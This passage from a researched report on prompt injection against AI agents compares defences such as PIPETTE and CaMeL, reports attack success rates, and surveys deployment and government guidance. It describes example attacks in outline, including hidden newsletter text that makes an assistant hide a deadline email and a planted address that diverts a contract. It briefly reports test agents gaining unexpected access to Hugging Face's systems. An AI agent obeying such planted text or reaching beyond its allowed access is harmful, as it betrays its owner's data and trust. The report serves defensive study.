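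### PIPETTE's results

To train the agent, PIPETTE has it make two checks in writing before each action. Does the latest tool result try to redirect the task? And does every planned tool call serve the user's request? It also corrects the model word by word. For each token $y$ that the agent writes, the method compares how likely the token would be under two opposite orders about the planted text:

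$$\log \frac{\Pr(y \mid \text{context, told to ignore the planted text})}{\Pr(y \mid \text{context, told to obey it})}$$

A positive value adds credit and a negative one subtracts it. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, this scoring identifies where the model went wrong. It works only in training, when the developer knows which text is hostile.

The next table shows how PIPETTE and some other defences performed with Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. The first two columns of figures are averages over five fixed attacks.

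| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIPETTE did best in every column, and none of its training tasks came from AgentDojo. But PIGuard and MELON also look strong here, and adaptive attacks defeated both in the earlier study.

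Two further attacks by He and colleagues rewrite the text after each failure, for up to about 250 tries per task. One explores a branching tree of rewrites, and the other is a genetic search.

| Model | Defence | Tree search succeeds | Genetic search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
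| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, another training method | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank its sources of instruction, but a genetic search still succeeded against it on 37 of 40 tasks.

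It is hard to estimate real risk from these rates. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are probably higher than the same attacks would achieve across all tasks. But the attacker was a small, 4-billion-parameter model with no information about PIPETTE. It broke undefended Llama-3.1-8B on only 7 of the 40 tasks and Meta-SecAlign on 5, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign in a different set-up. PIPETTE clearly improves on its rivals under equal conditions, but it has not been tested against an attacker as strong as the one Nasr and colleagues used.

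Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests questions for vendors who advertise testing against thousands of attacks. How many distinct techniques did the tests cover? How well did the agent resist an attacker with hundreds of tries, and how often did it still finish its work?

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. They assumed that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, so the system limits what that model can affect. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes a system with two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate reading model handles untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

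When the owner asks the assistant what is urgent in the inbox, the planning model writes a program that fetches the unread messages, has the reading model judge each one, and shows the owner the urgent ones. It writes this program before either model has read the newsletter. The interpreter then fetches the mail and passes each message to the reading model. The newsletter may fool that model completely, but the model can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores as a value. The program contains no step that marks a message as read, so the deadline message stays unread.

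In the notation used earlier, an ordinary agent chooses each action from a history $h_t$ that includes the newsletter. In CaMeL, the program $g$ depends only on the request $q$, and the untrusted text $u$ only produces a value $v$:

$$g = \text{Plan}(q), \qquad v = \text{Read}(u)$$

Changing $u$ can change $v$ but never $g$. If the program branches on $v$, changing $u$ can still affect which part of the program runs.

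Fixing the program in advance is not enough alone. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the client's latest email. If an attacker inserts false text into that email, the reading model may return the attacker's address. The program then makes the calls the owner wanted but sends the contract to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to every value: where it came from, and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For a document $d$ and a recipient $r$, one possible rule is

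$$\text{allow send}(d, r) \quad \text{only if} \quad r \in \text{Readers}(d)$$

The attacker's address isn't on the contract's list of readers, so the software blocks the email, however convincing the false text was.

The defence guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that data can't flow where the policy forbids it. It doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so rewording the newsletter wouldn't help the attacker. But it is only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write for each tool. If the policy allows contracts to go to any address found in the client's mail, the attack above succeeds.

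The approach can also reduce the number of user tasks an agent completes. In the tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed 56 of 97 ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 with it and 39 without. Under attack, both models completed fewer user tasks with CaMeL than with no defence. These are small models, and a more capable one might write better programs.

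The approach doesn't suit tasks that depend on content the agent has yet to read, which Wang and colleagues call context-dependent. If the owner says "do what my manager asks in her email", the planning model can't write the program until someone has read the email. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks because they suppress the content such tasks depend on, and then fail on realistic tasks that need it. They also found that defences that check an agent's actions can cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

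CaMeL leaves several attacks open. If the reading model receives all the messages together, text in the newsletter can still make it leave the contract out of its answer. Reading each message separately would prevent this, because that text could then distort only what the model reports about the newsletter. The planning model has to know what the tools do, so a poisoned tool description could influence the program it writes. CaMeL also trusts the owner's request, so it does not stop a hostile owner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

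None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked was of this type, so their results don't count against it. In the fixed tests by He and colleagues, 1.7% of attacks on Qwen3-4B with CaMeL still succeeded by the benchmark's measure. Some of these might have worked through a permitted call.

### A simpler rule: never all three

Few companies will rebuild an agent around two models and a set of policies. A simpler rule is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison, who described the Superhuman flaw, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection, so removing any one prevents the theft.

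The assistant has all three. Its owner could stop it from sending mail, and it could still summarise the inbox. But an image address in a reply can also carry data out, as the Superhuman and Microsoft cases showed, so the software would have to block such addresses too. Limiting the agent to certain channels isn't enough if the attacker can use a permitted one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandboxed agent may send mail, an injection can still hide private data in a plausible message.

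The rule is easy to apply to one agent in one session but harder to apply across several sessions or agents. If the assistant saves a false note from today's newsletter, that note could lead it to send data out next week, in a session with no untrusted content. A team of agents can also have all three abilities between them even if no single agent has more than two.

The rule also protects only against theft. The newsletter attack hides a message without sending anything out, and an agent that can't communicate with outsiders can still delete its owner's files.

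Its main drawback is that useful assistants often need all three. Answering a client's email means reading text from outside, looking up private information and sending a reply. For such tasks, the owner could approve each reply before it goes out.

### Asking the owner

Human approval works best for rare actions whose consequences the owner can judge. If the assistant needs permission to send a contract to an unfamiliar address, an attentive owner will probably refuse, whatever text led to the request. Approval has an advantage here over a filter, which would have to recognise that text as hostile.

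It does not protect against a user who is also the attacker. It is weak against a series of steps that each look reasonable, and against a false fact the owner can't check on the spot, such as a client's supposedly new bank details.

Frequent approval requests make people less careful. If the assistant asks 50 times a day and a proper check takes 20 seconds, the owner spends about 17 minutes a day on checks, nearly all of them for harmless actions. Many people would soon approve actions without reading the requests, or turn them off. Wang and colleagues also note that waiting for a person slows the agent.

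The software could ask its owner for confirmation only when a filter flags a message, but hostile messages are rare, so most of these warnings would be false. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, only about one warning in 112 is real. An owner who has dismissed a hundred false warnings is likely to dismiss the next one, even if it is real.

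The request must also describe the action accurately, which Claude in Chrome's request did not do in the "Buy Now" attack described earlier. If the model writes the description, the hostile text that produced the action may also influence how it is described. Ordinary software should therefore generate the description from the tool call, including the real recipient and the attached files. Even this description can mislead by omission. For example, "Mark message as read" sounds harmless if the request doesn't show that the message concerns a contract deadline.

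A developer can reduce approval requests by having the assistant ask once about the whole plan. With CaMeL, the owner could approve the program before the assistant reads any mail, and see further requests only when a policy blocks an action. This works for tasks the assistant can plan in advance, but other tasks require the owner to accept either more interruptions or more risk.

### Can injection be solved, or only contained?

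The main argument for containment, made by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that a language model can't separate commands from data as a database can, so there may never be a complete fix and developers should limit the damage instead.

Researchers have repeatedly reported near-zero attack success rates for defences that stronger attackers later broke. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can show that a defence fails but can never prove that it holds. In its 2025 account of protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes the work as "continuously hardening", which suggests ongoing maintenance more than a permanent fix.

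Optimists can point to the falling attack success rates in developers' system cards, and to headlines such as The Decoder's that one model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. They can also argue that the failed defences were trained on weak or fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that training made image-recognition models meaningfully more robust when it included a continuing search for new attacks, although only against the kinds of attack covered by the search. PIPETTE moves in that direction, but it collects its attacks once, against the model before training, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only afterwards.

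*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL, a defence that doesn't require fixing the model. The title's optimistic claim is reasonable for attacks that try to add a forbidden step. But CaMeL is also a form of containment, since the model that reads untrusted text remains as easy to fool as before.

Much of the disagreement is about how reliable a defence must be before the problem counts as solved. A bank that processes payments from emails needs something close to a guarantee that malicious text will fail, because attackers will look for the one text in a thousand that works. An assistant that only suggests which newsletters to read may be safe enough if its model resists 99.8% of attempts, and some developers report rates like that on their own tests.

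People want agents to act on what they read, so even an agent that separated instructions from data better would still have to decide which data to act on. If a client writes that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the assistant should change the calendar, but probably not if a stranger writes the same thing. Neither message needs to contain an instruction. To decide correctly, the assistant needs information about whom its owner trusts, and on which matters. The owner has to provide this information, or the software has to infer it from something an attacker can't forge.

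## Why understanding lags behind deployment

In 2024, Mo and colleagues claimed that people were deploying agents faster than anyone understood the risks, but they had little except GitHub stars to measure deployment with. Better figures now exist for how many organisations use agents and how much developers publish about testing them, but figures on the permissions people give their agents are still patchy.

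### How many organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

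With 595 respondents from large organisations, a rise of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But an organisation that uses agents only on its IT help desk counts towards the 40%. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function. The answers also come from employees, who may not all apply the definition strictly, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The survey counts organisations rather than agents, so it doesn't show whether companies that already used agents now run more of them.

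### What the agents can do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al.) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things on a computer, choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls unaided, so an attacker who hijacked any of the 30 could do some damage.

How much damage an attack does depends partly on when a person can step in. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. The five browser agents work at levels 4 and 5, and two of them give the user no easy way to intervene before they finish. At least six of the 13 business platforms can run agents that start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, with nobody involved in the task itself. An outside attacker can use the same email to start the agent and deliver the hostile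 text. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously do not.

These figures describe what the products allow, and customers may have switched some of it off. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design a system. One of its examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It gives no figures for how common this is.

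### What developers publish about testing

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Twenty-five of the 30 agents disclose no results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no public information about testing by outsiders. The table gives the number of agents for which they did find something:

| Information found | Agents out of 30 |
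|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

The two counts for outside testing do not cover four of the agents. According to a case study in the same paper, only two agents have their own safety report. The business platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

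An empty entry means that nothing was public. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and shown the results only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments. A company with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them then, although some companies ignore academics' emails regardless of their results.

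So the Index is better evidence of what buyers can find out than of what developers know. If the owner's assistant were one of these 30 products, the owner would probably find no published test of it. The developer may have tested it thoroughly in private, but customers can't learn from those tests unless the developer shares the results.

The count also weights every product equally. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI had information in one. If most people use the well-documented products, published tests cover a larger share of actual use than four in 30.

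Mo and colleagues' claim was about speed, so testing it requires figures from at least two dates. McKinsey's survey provides these for adoption, but nothing comparable exists for safety disclosure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, the first Index covered 67 systems, with data collected from August 2024 to January 2025. Both it and the second Index found little public information about safety. But the second used stricter inclusion criteria and different questions, so comparing their totals wouldn't show whether developers have become more open.

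### Models change faster than studies appear

The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition ended on 6 April, and the paper about it, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, appeared about 16 weeks later, on 28 July. That is quick for research, but the leading model could easily change twice in that time. Epoch AI (2026), a group that tracks progress in AI, finds that a model typically spends only about seven weeks at the top of the group's capability index.

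Surveys take longer still. The review by Hossain and colleagues stops at December 2025, and they warn that databases may not have fully indexed papers from late 2024 onwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) first appeared seven weeks after its cutoff, but its entries are now nine months old.

Old test results still have some value after a new model takes the lead. Companies keep using the older model, and in the competition, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Testers can also replay old attacks on a new model within days. Finding new attacks takes longer because it requires skilled people, and a model that resists the old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

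### Too many configurations to test

A developer who can choose among 5 models and switch each of 20 tools on or off has

$$5 \times 2^{20} = 5{,}242{,}880$$

possible agents. Testing each one for a minute would take about ten years.

Testers don't need to try every configuration, because many attacks involve only one or two tools, such as one that reads mail and one that sends it. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, so testing every pair with every model takes 950 configurations. Each configuration needs many runs, because the same attack text may succeed on one run and fail on the next. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a tester needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time. Testing a single attack text on all 950 configurations would therefore take 570,000 runs. That total leaves out variations in the system prompt and the contents of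 the memory, as well as attacks that need three or more tools.

The problem is smaller than it appears from these numbers because most agents are built on a few families of models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so researchers can learn about many products from a good test of one model. That test can't replace testing the product itself, however. As described earlier, the same Claude model resisted every attack in a restricted programming environment but failed far more often when it operated a screen.

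Often nobody is clearly responsible for the whole combination. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third its tools, while the customer sets the permissions. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe safeguards that customers can set up themselves but document no sandboxing. A customer may be the first to run a particular combination and may not know how to test it.

The joint guidance calls reliable validation "nearly impossible" because results from existing tests can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. It also notes that agents may behave differently during evaluation. "Nearly impossible" seems too strong for comparisons between models, where replaying the same attacks has been informative, but it is a fairer description of certifying that a particular agent is secure.

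### Flaws without an identifier or a complete fix

When someone reports a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can list it under a public identifier, name the affected versions and release a patch. Customers can then check whether they have installed the patch. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, largely fits this pattern because it has a public database entry and a fix.

A model's tendency to obey a persuasive email is harder to record in this way. The flaw isn't in a particular line of code, and it may show up in only one attempt out of 200. Retraining usually makes it rarer without removing it. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, indirect injections succeeded much less often than before, but some still worked. A customer can't confirm that kind of improvement the way they can confirm that a patch is installed, and the same training might make some other wording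 more effective.

Giving every successful attack text its own identifier would also be of little use, because the 2025 competition alone produced more than 62,000 successes, many of them variations on a few tricks. A list of techniques, with the products each one works on and its success rate, would be more useful, but someone would have to measure the rates again after each update.

Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index have a bug bounty or another way to report flaws. Staufer and colleagues documented no reporting channel for the other 12, so a researcher who found a problem in one of these might not know whom to tell.

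### Few incidents become public

Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in the Index. An earlier account, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports five. Both counts cover the same 30 agents, so the number evidently depends on how people search and what they count as an incident.

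Victims may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. Six of the agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable identifying details that a site could check. One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. If someone hijacks one of the six and makes it place false orders, the shop sees what looks like a dishonest customer and has no reason to report an attack on an agent.

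The company that runs a hijacked agent may have trouble noticing the attack too. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that approves purchases. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to it and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Twelve of the 30 agents in the Index offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

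An organisation that discovers an attack may keep quiet about it, particularly if it has lost customers' data. Researchers, by contrast, have an incentive to publish what they find, which may be one reason so many public cases come from security companies.

### Pressure to release, and the comfort of a quiet year

Developers often publish capability results because they help sell the product, but security results can hurt sales. A company that reports a 5% attack success rate can look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's product is less secure. In the Index, agents with published capability benchmarks often had no published safety evaluation.

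Customers are under pressure as well. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it so far. Respondents who reported the largest gains were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. This gives other companies a reason to hurry, although it doesn't show that agents caused the gains, since a well-run company may be good at both achieving gains and scaling agents.

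Security concerns also discourage some buyers from adopting agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement on this among responses to the US government's early 2026 request for comments on agent security. A developer with convincing test results should therefore be able to win customers with them, but only if buyers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. That is hard to do from a single percentage, because results differ so much between fixed and adaptive tests.

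Once an agent is running, a year without trouble makes people more confident. Whether it should depends on how much hostile text the agent has met and how likely the owner was to notice a successful attack. Let $k$ be the number of hostile texts that the agent reads, $p$ the chance that each one succeeds, and $d$ the chance that the owner notices a success. If the texts are independent,

$$P(\text{nothing noticed}) = (1 - pd)^k$$

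Suppose the owner thinks the assistant is equally likely to be weak, with $p = 5\%$, or strong, with $p = 0.2\%$, and would notice one in ten successful attacks. If ten hostile emails arrive in a year, the chance that the owner notices no successful attacks is 95% for the weak assistant and 99.8% for the strong one. Noticing none should therefore raise the owner's belief that the assistant is strong only from 50% to 51%. If a thousand hostile emails arrive, noticing none should raise it to 99%. The numbers are made up, but the calculation shows why an organisation that is rarely attacked learns almost nothing from having had no problems.

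Confidence can also lead people to give an agent more to do. In the guidance's purchasing example, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, without anyone deciding that it is safe enough for this new role.

### What governments have done

In the United States, most of the work has come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 8 January 2026, the government published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. The law firm Pillsbury gives 9 March as the deadline for comments.

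According to Riggs and colleagues' summary of the replies, most respondents agreed that agents bring new threats and thought that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting. They also wanted the government to issue practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

CAISI is also working on standards through NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which begins by supporting industry-led standards. It aims for both agents that people adopt "with confidence" and American leadership in the technology. Involving the companies makes sense because they know the systems best, but they also want tests that their products can pass. The initiative's goals of wide adoption and security may also conflict.

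The joint guidance is the most direct official advice so far. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) did so the next day. They wrote it with the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security agencies. The agencies advise organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They say that designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

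By this standard the owner's assistant shouldn't be handling contracts or invoices. Yet the same document says that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The agencies don't say how many of these agents do work that their advice would rule out, but at least some organisations seem to have gone further than the agencies consider wise.

The guidance describes the OWASP and MITRE threat lists as focused on language models, which is already slightly out of date. Its own reading list includes OWASP's list for agents, and MITRE has been adding techniques specific to agents.

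In July the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its call for care after models working on a benchmark in an OpenAI test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that the directorate said the event highlighted opportunities as well as risks. No outside attacker misled these models, so the case offers little evidence about prompt injection. But it shows that during a test of their capabilities, agents can act in ways that even the company that built them does not expect.

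None of these measures requires a developer to test an agent or publish the results. NIST asked for information and is supporting voluntary standards, and the joint guidance consists of recommendations. General laws, or rules for industries such as banking and medicine, may still apply to some agents. Pillsbury expects that the standards could later influence what public bodies buy and how regulators supervise financial firms, which would give the standards some force without a new law.

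Legally requiring developers to test their agents would help only if the tests were demanding. If the tests used a fixed set of attacks, developers could pass by training their models on that set, and customers might then trust the agents more than they should. Requiring companies to report incidents would avoid this problem and supply information that is now largely missing, although companies can report only the incidents they notice.

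### The case that the gap is closing

One argument that the gap is closing is that developers and governments now cooperate in ways that barely existed in early 2024. The British and American government institutes coordinated the judging of the 2025 competition, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it. Some of the 22 models were not yet on sale, so their developers could learn about weaknesses before customers encountered them. The 16-week delay in publication therefore overstates how far behind the developers were.

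Governments also test agents together. The UK AI Security Institute describes an exercise with institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea, the third in a series that began in November 2024. Its purpose was to agree on good methods for testing agents. Common methods should eventually make results easier to compare, but the exercise doesn't establish that products on sale are secure.

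This cooperation has improved understanding of models, but products have benefited less evenly. Claude, ChatGPT and Codex are the only agents in the Index with documented outside testing, and all three come from companies that sponsored the competition. Other developers benefit if they build on the same models, but outside testers haven't publicly examined what those developers added.

The strongest argument rests on measured success rates. In OpenAI's own test, the success rate of indirect injections fell about eighteenfold from one model to the next, while the share of large-company respondents scaling agents grew about one and a half times in a year. If the number of attacks on agents had grown in proportion to that share, and each successful attack had done the same harm as before, total harm would have fallen.

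Both assumptions could be wrong. A company that was already scaling agents may now use many more of them, with wider permissions, without changing its survey answer. The eighteenfold figure also comes from the developer's own test, and adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones against the same model. Still, the claim that the risk is growing requires evidence that exposure has grown faster than resistance, and the available figures don't show this.

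Sceptics of the gap also note that few sophisticated attacks have been seen. Google found mostly pranks and crude attempts on the public web, and researchers carried out most of the best-known attacks on products. If criminals were stealing large sums through hijacked agents, some victims would notice the missing money even if they didn't know how it had disappeared. The lack of reports of missing money is therefore reasonable evidence against very large losses so far. It is much weaker evidence about stolen information, because the owner still has the original and may never learn that someone copied it. It is also weak evidence about next year, when agents may control more money and attract more capable criminals.

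Finally, researchers found many of the flaws described earlier because they could examine deployed products, with real mail servers and browser extensions that no benchmark had included. In 2025, for example, security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into Perplexity's browser, Comet, and Perplexity has published research on reducing such attacks. A developer who waited for complete understanding before releasing anything would wait indefinitely and miss much of this information.

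But Comet also shows the limits of learning from deployment. It works at the highest levels of autonomy in the Index, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it and no outside testing. Its users bore the risk while others found the flaws. Learning from deployment works best when mistakes do little harm and someone records them. When an assistant drafts replies for its owner to send, its developer can learn from many mistakes that do little harm. If the assistant can pay invoices unsupervised, the same mistake may cost the owner a great deal of money, and the developer will learn nothing from it unless somebody traces the loss back to the email that caused it.
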